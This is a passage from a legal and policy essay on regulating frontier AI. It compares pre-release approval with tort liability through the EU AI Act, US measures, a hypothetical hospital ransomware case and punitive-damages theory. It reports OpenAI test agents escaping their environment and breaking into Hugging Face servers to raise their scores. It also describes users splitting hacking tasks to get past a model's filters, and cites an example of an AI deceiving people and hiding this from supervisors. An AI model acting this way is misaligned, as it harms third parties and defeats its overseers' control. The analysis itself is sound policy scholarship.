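The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or by examining the source code. "Where necessary and appropriate", it can require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

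Most of this works like a stop order after release, backed by duties that apply earlier. Developers can read the duties in the Act and in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. They have much less guidance about when the Commission would withdraw a model, because the phrase "necessary and appropriate" leaves it a lot of discretion. Officials must still act under a known law, and a judge can review their decisions.

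Recalling a model with published weights would achieve less, because existing copies would stay in use even if the developer took down the files and European companies stopped offering them.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Kind of control | Published standards | Deadline | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Neither: voluntary review | No, the test is classified | Access of up to 30 days, but no date for a decision | The order creates no right to it |
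| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Stop order after release | No | None announced | Probably limited to constitutional claims |
| GPT-5.6 request | Neither in law, a delay in practice | No | None announced | No formal decision to appeal against |
| August framework | Officially neither | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| 29 September order | Neither: changes a term | Not applicable | 60 days to draft a definition | Not applicable |
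| Joint Commitment | Neither: voluntary promises | Broad principles only | None announced | No enforcement mechanism |
| Senate proposal | Prior restraint | No text yet | Unknown | Yes, if the company sues |
| EU AI Act | Mainly a stop order after release | Yes, though broad on withdrawal | Two weeks for the developer to notify | Yes |

The American measures with the most effect in 2026 had the fewest safeguards. Officials kept one model from the public for nineteen days and another for twelve without publishing a standard, setting a time limit or going before a judge. The executive order has a public text, but it could not have blocked either release.

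### Is informal approval better than a licensing law?

One advantage of the informal method is speed. Mark and Scher allow an agency seven or eight months to write its rules, which is longer than the time between the announcement of Mythos and the secret framework. In June, officials and engineers took less than three weeks to find a fix that satisfied the government, and the customers who had lost Fable got it back. A formal refusal followed by litigation might have taken much longer.

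Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that one man controls releases without authority from Congress. He suggests that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. He cites no case where it has done either, and his organisation opposes this president on most things. But outsiders could not easily detect such favouritism while the rules and decisions are secret. The administration was also already in court with Anthropic over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner's complaint is much the same as the one John Locke made about the broad wording of the Licensing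 Act.

Conner wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions and to require public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's position is close to his. In its statement of 12 June, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When access returned, the company asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to want such rules, because a company of its size can afford to comply more easily than a small rival. It had also just lost its newest product overnight to a letter that gave no reasons, which might lead any developer to prefer a law.

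Other critics want less control. Stratfor warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models may slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs. The Anthropic case gives some support to this concern, because foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off in an afternoon. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A public approval system would also cause delays, but foreign customers such as hospitals could find out in advance what might interrupt their service.

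Rejecting a licensing law may not leave developers free to release what they like. Just Security's article argues that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private orders to use. English ministers without a licenser similarly resorted to searches, and Lord Camden could rule against them only because John Entick had sued.

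## How would liability replace approval for AI models?

No American court seems to have ruled on a claim by a third party whom a criminal attacked with a frontier model's help, so a hypothetical case is needed to show how liability would work without approval before release.

### A hospital sues a developer

Suppose a man pays for access to a frontier model and tells it that a hospital group has hired him to test its security. He gets round the model's filters against hacking requests by splitting the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. The model finds a flaw in the hospitals' remote-login software, which the hospitals could have repaired months earlier, and writes a program to exploit it. The man uses it to lock the computers of three hospitals for nine days. The group loses $40 million, and a stroke patient is permanently disabled because her ambulance has to drive to another town.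 The police never find the man. The group sues the model's developer for negligence.

The hospital must first show that the developer had a legal duty to take care. American courts rarely make anyone protect strangers from criminals, but they are readier to do so when the defendant's own activity created the danger. They also consider how a duty would affect everyone else, and this has usually protected publishers. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free-speech group FIRE, recalls two people who picked and ate mushrooms that their guidebook described as safe, and then needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book. Tone fears that developers facing broad liability would make their models refuse to discuss whole subjects, such as medicine or home repair. The developer would argue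 that its model, like the book, only supplied information. The hospital could convincingly answer that the program did damage without anyone having to read and believe it.

Next comes breach, the failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a better filter costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million attack from 8 per cent to 3 per cent. It saves an expected $5 million, so it was negligent to do without it. If it cut the chance only to 7 per cent, it would save $1 million and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

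Nobody would have such exact figures at trial. The hospital's lawyers would look at what rival developers did, the developer's own safety policy, and its test results, which a court can order it to hand over. A memo warning that customers could defeat the filters by splitting up a task would badly damage the developer's defense.

To prove causation, the hospital has to show that the attack would probably not have succeeded if the developer had taken care. The developer will reply that the man could have used another model. The claim could fail if the developer has evidence, like Anthropic's in the Fable 5 dispute, that weaker models could find the same flaws. The developer will also blame the criminal. Courts usually reject this excuse if the crime was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. Tone argues that the developer of a general-purpose model has little reason to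 foresee any particular crime, but accepts that repeated warnings about similar misuse would weaken that defence.

The patient's injury clearly counts as damage, but the hospital's financial loss may not. In negligence cases, courts generally refuse compensation for a purely financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. California's highest court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. The hospital would have to argue that locked files are damaged property, and courts have disagreed about whether they are.

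Some defences reduce the award without defeating the claim. The hospitals had left a known flaw unrepaired, so a jury might find them partly to blame. A limit on liability in the developer's terms of service might bind a customer, but it would not bind the hospitals if they had never agreed to it.

Suppose the jury assigns 60 per cent of the blame to the attacker, 25 per cent to the developer and 15 per cent to the hospitals. The hospitals bear their own $6 million. In some American states the developer would pay only its own share, $10 million. In others it would also have to pay the missing attacker's $24 million, for a total of $34 million. The same carelessness can therefore cost a developer more than three times as much in one state as in another, assuming it has the money.

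### Where strict liability changes the result

Strict liability removes one step from this case, the proof of breach. The hospital still has to prove causation and damage.

| What the evidence shows | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer left out a cheap filter that would have stopped the attack | Hospital wins | Hospital wins |
| The developer used the best filters available, and the attacker found a new way round them | Hospital loses | Hospital wins |
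| Another model would have served the attacker equally well | Hospital probably loses | Hospital probably loses |
| The loss is purely financial | Hospital probably loses | Hospital probably loses |
| Nobody can tell which model the attacker used | Hospital loses | Hospital loses |

The two rules differ only when the developer was careful, or when the hospital cannot prove that the developer was careless. The second situation could be common, because there are few settled standards of care for AI developers. Strict liability also affects decisions that a court would struggle to review. A jury can judge whether a filter was worth $2 million, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer should have released the model at all. A developer that expects to pay for every loss has to consider that question itself. But it may also hold back a useful model, because it would pay for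 all the harm and earn only part of the benefit.

American law has two kinds of strict liability that might apply. The older kind covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It might not help the hospital, because courts hesitate to extend it to harm caused by someone else's crime. In 1981 Indiana's highest court ruled for a quarry company after a thief stole its dynamite and used it to bomb a house.

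The other kind is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product. When the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, which raises many of the same questions as reasonable care. Tone objects to using product liability for chatbots at all. The court in the mushroom case said that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, and Tone concludes that a chatbot's answers are not products either.

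### An unknown attacker and an open model

The hospital can win without finding the attacker, but it has to find out which model he used. If the developer hosted the model, it may have a record of his requests, and a court can order a search for that record. But if the developer deletes such records quickly, the hospital may never be able to prove its case.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model runs it on his own computer and leaves no record with the developer. Even if the police find the model on his laptop, he may have retrained it to remove its safeguards, and the developer will say that it never released that version. The developer may also be in a country whose courts would not enforce the judgment. Misuse of such a model is foreseeable. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the British security company Mindgard got round the safeguards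 of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But a developer could foresee misuse without its model having caused a particular attack.

In 1980 California's highest court dealt with a similar problem. It let women sue the makers of DES, a pregnancy drug that had harmed them before birth, although they could not prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. Each company had to pay damages according to its share of the market. That was reasonable because the pills were all alike. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a court would have less reason to divide damages between developers by market share.

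John Locke wanted every book to carry the name of someone who would answer for it. A developer's name on an open-weight model satisfies Locke's rule when the model is released, but the hospital can't tell from the names which of several developers to sue.

Victims who can't reach the attacker may sue the organization they dealt with directly. After a ransomware attack on an Alabama hospital in 2019, Teiranni Kidd sued the hospital, alleging that staff hadn't noticed her baby was in distress because the computers were down. The stroke patient might do the same, and the hospital would then pay for a danger that the developer was better placed to reduce.

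### The lawsuits now in court

In August 2026 Tone cited a tracker that listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Many of them concern what a chatbot told its user. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung. A father says that Google's Gemini sent his son on violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide. The free-speech defence is strongest in these cases because the harm, as with a pamphlet, came from someone reading the words and acting on them. Courts have decided few of the main questions, partly because companies settle. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a suit over a boy's suicide, the same suit that had led to the free-speech ruling of May 2025.

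The claims most similar to the hospital case arise from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get data that would improve their scores. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Tone, who opposes most liability for chatbot answers, thinks ordinary tort law should cover attacks like this because they damage real systems.

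Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers meant to block high-risk hacking. LASST is asking for an order against further unauthorised access, but not for damages. Because Hugging Face has not joined the case, LASST has to show some loss of its own, and it relies on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

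LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. The law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That defence would have been the most awkward one for victims of AI agents. But the law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. LASST must also show that OpenAI violated the hacking statute, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company knew.

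California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. According to the complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days, OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. He wants an order to stop the harm, the profits OpenAI made from these practices, and $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would be $1.75 million, which OpenAI could easily pay, if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

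### How these claims differ from seditious libel

Bonta's suit resembles the English prosecutions after 1695 more than the hospital's claim does. A public official brings it in the name of the public. He does not have to prove what any particular person lost, and much of his case is that OpenAI put people at risk. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, accuses the company of having "misled and endangered" the public.

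The resemblance has limits. Ministers used seditious libel to protect their own reputations, whereas California is complaining about break-ins at other people's computers. OpenAI could also answer the charge of deception by proving that its public statements about its testing were true, a defence that Richard Francklin did not have in 1731.

Minnesota also relied on public nuisance when it closed Jay Near's newspaper in the 1920s. An order that OpenAI keep its agents out of other companies' servers would raise little free-speech difficulty, since breaking into a server is not speech. An order restricting what its models may tell people would be much closer to the one in *Near*.

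The hospital's claim is less like seditious libel, because a private victim decides whether to sue and must prove actual damage. A government that dislikes a model's political output cannot bring such a claim unless the model has injured it.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Reports differ on whether they had formally introduced it by then. As 葉 describes it, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, with different tests for two groups:

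- An operator, meaning someone who runs an AI agent, would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable measures against hacking when it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. Hawley told a Senate hearing that people who recklessly make a product should be responsible if it were to "crash a hospital ER", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

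The existing Act lets victims sue hackers but rules out suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so the bill would give the hospital a federal claim that it lacks today. The bill's test for developers is essentially negligence. This standard is familiar in suits for damages, but it is severe for a crime because a developer could be guilty of hacking without intending it or even knowing about it. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

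Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that criminal hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because those laws require proof of intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the Act for attacks by AI agents, with strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Under that proposal, the stroke patient would not have to prove carelessness if the court treated the model as an AI agent, but the hospital still might have to.

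Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The hospital is a third party because it never bought anything from the developer, so the draft is aimed at cases like this one.

Other proposals would limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the models work. It would not protect reckless developers, and it would not block the hospital's claim, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client. The Senate talks on blocking unsafe models might have a larger effect, because a federal law that overrode state AI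 laws could cancel California's ban on blaming the AI. If badly drafted, it might also affect ordinary negligence claims, which depend mostly on state law.

### The law in the European Union

The EU is about to apply a form of strict liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

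A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules address much of the criticism that victims can never prove what happened inside an AI system. A manufacturer can still usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

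If the invented attack happened in France, the stroke patient could sue under the Directive for her injury. The manufacturer would not owe her less just because a criminal had exploited the defect. The hospital group could not sue under the Directive, which compensates only individuals, and only for injury or certain losses of property and data. It would have to seek its $40 million under ordinary French law. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover some published weights.

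The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's failure to follow certain safety rules had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital therefore has to rely on national rules of proof, which differ between member states.

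### Liability instead of approval, or alongside it?

Some writers want to rely mainly on liability instead of advance rules. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) propose it as "the key regulatory mechanism" in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. They criticise the draft of the EU's AI Act for trying to work backwards from every possible harm to its causes. The draft would have required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which they think conflicts with basic statistics. It would also have required human supervision of systems that produce far too many results for people to check. Under liability, a company would have to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it after a breach of the law. Courts would divide responsibility between the developer and the business using the model according to where the problem arose.

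This argument works well for a bank whose AI system misjudges loan applicants because of bad data. It applies less well to the hospital case, since the model did what the attacker asked and better data might have made it better at hacking. Kretschmer and colleagues also note that societies do control a few technologies in advance, such as nuclear power and human cloning. Supporters of approval think frontier AI belongs with those exceptions, and a general preference for acting after harm occurs cannot show that they are wrong.

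In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that tort law should be central to AI governance. His main reason is that developers know more about their models than any regulator does, so the law should make them pay for the risks and let them find the best precautions. He considers negligence too weak because courts tend to examine only a few obvious precautions. He would instead treat the development of the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, and would add punitive damages to account for harms too large for anyone to pay for.

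Dickinson also prefers courts to regulators, but he wouldn't have legislators write the rules either. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need, that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant for them, and that agencies are slow to correct their rules. On this view, the Hawley–Murphy bill would be a mistake even though it is about liability. Judges do have the advantage of deciding on facts instead of forecasts. But they can only develop the law if cases reach judgment, and when a case settles, other developers don't learn what the law requires of them.

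Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung are more cautious about liability in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Lawfare, 2024). They accept that tort law already applies to frontier AI and can encourage care while legislators deliberate. They want it to work alongside regulation, because some harms would be too large for damages to repair and others too widely spread for individual lawsuits. Anderljung also co-wrote the 2023 paper that considered licensing for frontier models.

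Hawley likewise wants both licensing and liability. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a framework in 2023 that combined licences for advanced models with a right to sue. In 2025 he introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let individuals, states and the federal government sue. The bill also has a section against unfair contract terms that limit liability. A separate 2025 bill that he sponsored with Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the two bills would set back American AI and the economy.

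Approval and liability can work together. An approval agency can miss a danger that only appears when millions of people use a model, and a court can then make the developer pay damages. The agency's tests can also give the hospital evidence about what the developer knew. The two conflict only if approval protects a developer from being sued, which some developers might reasonably ask for in return for submitting to tests.

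Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. It came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have prevented it, whereas a liability claim can cover a developer's conduct at any stage. But OpenAI was subject to ordinary tort law throughout, and by its own count it lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

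## Can liability deter vast and irreversible harm?

The threat of a lawsuit did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but no rule prevents every accident. It is fairer to judge liability by whether it makes developers take the precautions that are worth their cost, and whether it still does so when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for, or impossible to undo.

### Shavell's four factors

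In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell named four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the authorities or the people creating the risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law mostly fitted these factors, since courts handled ordinary accidents and agencies handled serious hazards to health and the environment.

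Developers know more about their own models than any agency does, which favours liability. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge to prevent it, while a regulator often has to write one rule for companies whose risks differ. Rules also go out of date. An essay in Lawfare gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a fixed size, which would miss a smaller model whose new design made it dangerous.

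The developers' advantage in knowledge is smaller for the worst risks. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that nobody yet understands well how a model might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. He also argues that liability discourages developers from finding out. If a test reveals a danger, a plaintiff can use the record to show that the company knew about it, and a company that never ran the test has no such record. Testing can also help a company in court by showing reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan thinks the perverse incentive is especially troubling here because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as secret intelligence about who is planning attacks.

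A large developer could easily pay for the $40 million in damage from the attack on the hospitals, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. This is a reason to use liability for ordinary harms and regulation for the largest ones.

An injurer may escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to its source, or because the harm is spread so thinly that no victim has enough reason to sue. Both can happen with AI, as when an attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), adds a harder case. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI rushes out something dangerous to stay ahead. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would make it pay.

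When injurers sometimes escape liability, courts can compensate by raising damages in the cases they do decide. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains that if a company pays for one in four of the harms it causes, awards of four times the damage restore its incentive to take care. Raising the award has no effect on a company that cannot pay even the original amount.

Administrative cost slightly favours liability. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, but lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong, whereas an agency costs money every year. For frontier AI, administrative cost matters less than the other factors. A $100 million review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm by one in 100,000, although the resulting delay might cost far more than the review.

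In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell worked out how some of these factors combine. If companies always faced a lawsuit and could always pay in full, liability alone would be best, because each company would take the right amount of care for its own risk. If they paid for very little of the harm, regulation alone would do as well as using both. Between these extremes, the best policy combines the two. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because fear of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. The best policy for frontier AI therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm a developer would pay for.

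### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages for the harm it may cause. In Shavell's model, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, q the chance that the company then faces a lawsuit, h the harm, and y everything the company owns. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × h. If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds what the company owns, the company spends too little on care.

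Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 0.10 per cent to 0.05 per cent. It saves society an expected $5 billion (0.05 per cent of $10 trillion), so the developer ought to take it. But a developer with only $1 trillion to lose saves an expected $0.5 billion, so it will decline the precaution even if it is certain to lose in court. If it has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, its expected saving falls to $0.25 billion.

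A stake of $1 trillion is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That value is still well short of the $4 trillion stake at which the precaution would start to pay for itself.

| What the developer stands to lose | What the precaution saves it | Does it spend the $2 billion? |
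|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $1.75 trillion | $0.875 billion | No |
| $4 trillion | $2 billion | It breaks even |
| $10 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

A developer owned by a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, may have more to lose, but only if a court can reach the parent company's assets.

Even these figures overstate how much a company could lose through liability. A company's market value is what investors will pay for a share of its future profits, and a disaster could destroy it long before a trial, because customers would leave and the government might close the company. By the time a court ordered payment, the shares might be almost worthless and the victims would get little.

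The deterrent would shrink too. Shareholders who would lose everything in the disaster already have a reason to avoid it, worth $0.5 billion in the example, with or without tort law. Liability adds to that reason only if the disaster leaves assets for a court to take.

#### Would negligence work better?

Negligence might work better than strict liability for harms this large, because a careful company would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries the same chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either accident would ruin the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to pick the safer one, which gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it took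 reasonable care.

This helps only up to a point. In the $2 billion example, suppose a developer that takes the precaution will owe nothing. Taking it then avoids a 0.10 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected saving of $1 billion. That is twice the saving under strict liability but still only half the cost of the precaution, so the developer would rather be negligent.

Ramakrishnan's other example has the same limit. A developer with $5 billion chooses between three safety programmes that reduce the risk of a $200 billion harm. The basic one costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent risk, the advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 per cent, and the comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 per cent. He thinks negligence would encourage both of the better programmes. It would encourage the advanced one if that were enough to satisfy a court. But the developer would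 never spend $200 million to avoid liability, because with the basic programme it would spend $10 million and face an expected loss of $50 million, which is 1 per cent of its $5 billion.

#### After a first disaster

Liability could also make a developer more reckless after it has caused serious harm. Suppose the harm is large enough to bankrupt it, and the trial is two years away. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer may then gamble on a risky new model that might earn enough to save it. If the gamble causes a second disaster, the developer loses little more, because it was already facing bankruptcy.

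A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) proposes that AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them cannot pay, with riskier companies contributing more. This would give rivals a reason to watch each other. But five companies worth $1 trillion each could cover at most half of a $10 trillion harm, and the company deciding whether to spend $2 billion would still lose no more than its own $1 trillion. When a reader suggested sharing liability among everyone involved, Weil replied in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this would increase the largest payable harm less than tenfold.

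Nuclear power raised this problem decades earlier. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reactor accident could do more damage than any industry could pay for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, although the damage from an accident can exceed that cap.

### When there is no court, no recall or no lawsuit

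Nobody could sue after human extinction or enforce a judgment after the courts had collapsed, however rich or well insured the defendant was. The people who run AI companies have a strong reason for caution because they would die in such a disaster too, but tort law does not strengthen that reason. It may also be weaker than it looks, because an executive who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway may think that holding back would protect nobody.

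England's law of seditious libel punished a pamphlet for its harmful tendency, so a court could act before any harm occurred. A modern law could similarly punish a reckless release before it led to a disaster that the company, the prosecutor or the court might not survive. Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible responses to judgment-proof injurers, who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. However, the prosecutor would need much the same evidence as an approval agency, namely a forecast of what the model might do, and would present it only after the release. If the law did not name the dangerous abilities, developers would also have to guess what was criminal, as English printers did.

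#### Weights that nobody can recall

A harm can be modest at first and still be impossible to stop. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the threat of further lawsuits gives it a reason to act quickly. If it publishes the weights instead, liability can influence its decisions only before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model. Afterwards it may owe damages for years of attacks that it can no longer prevent, and each award leaves less money for later victims.

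Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to control than trained models. Models are easy to copy and share, while the chips used to train them are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The paper suggests that governments could enforce safety rules by controlling access to chips, but only against risks that justify control in advance.

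The argument from irreversibility is that a developer cannot take back weights it has published, but can still publish them next month if it holds them back now. If it expects to learn something in the meantime that could change its mind, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of risks and benefits leaves out.

One good reply is that waiting achieves little if a competitor is about to publish a similar model. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open Chinese models would match the company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan, who cites the prediction, adds that once such abilities are common, publishing a capable model might help defenders more than attackers, though he calls this an open empirical question. Both replies are weaker for a model that is well ahead of every other, because waiting then gives the public time to prepare.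 They are weaker still for biological weapons, where a defence such as a vaccine may take much longer to produce than an attack.

#### Small harms that nobody sues over

Suppose a faulty AI system costs 50 million people $40 each. The total loss is $2 billion, but no sensible person would hire a lawyer to recover $40. Shavell shows that an injurer won't take a precaution if each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, even when the precaution would cost a hundredth of the harm and prevent it completely. Some losses give nobody a legal claim at all. Weil includes political disinformation and election interference among these.

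These harms are a poor argument for requiring approval before release, because an agency might miss them too. Class actions, in which one case covers many victims, and lawsuits by state attorneys general are a better remedy, because they let someone sue over the whole $2 billion.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation. He wants courts to make developers pay for those risks earlier, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation when a smaller harm is evidence that a model might have caused a far larger one.

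Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. Suppose a jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

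By Weil's own reasoning, that award is too small unless the smaller harm was certain to happen. A developer pays punitive damages only if the smaller harm occurs, so the court has to divide the expected cost of the catastrophe by the chance of the smaller harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion harm, which makes the expected cost $1 billion. If the smaller harm is a provable $100 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, punitive damages must be $100 billion, a thousand times the proven damage.

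The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the same result. The punitive award, S, is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, here $1 billion. C_P is the compensation due to this plaintiff, $100 million. C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, here 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million. The last fraction compares this kind of injury with others. It is larger if the precautions that prevent the injury also do a lot to prevent a disaster, and it equals 1 if only one kind of injury is possible. With that fraction at 1, S is $1 billion × 100, or $100 billion.

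Weil says that C_T should be easy to estimate because it is just the harm the system has done. But if a court used the actual harm of $100 million, the award would fall to $1 billion. The developer would have a 1 in 100 chance of paying it, so its expected payment would be $10 million, or 1 per cent of the risk it had created.

#### Would the Constitution allow it?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks legislation is the most likely way to change both rules.

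The constitutional limit on the size of awards is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's plan needs punitive awards of 200 times the compensation in his own example, and 1,000 times in the example above.

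*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is more favourable to him. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages, more than 500 times as much, and the leading opinion took account of the harm the defendant's scheme might have done if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, a group that would include nearly everyone harmed by a $10 trillion disaster. It explained that the potential harm in its earlier decisions was harm to the plaintiff.

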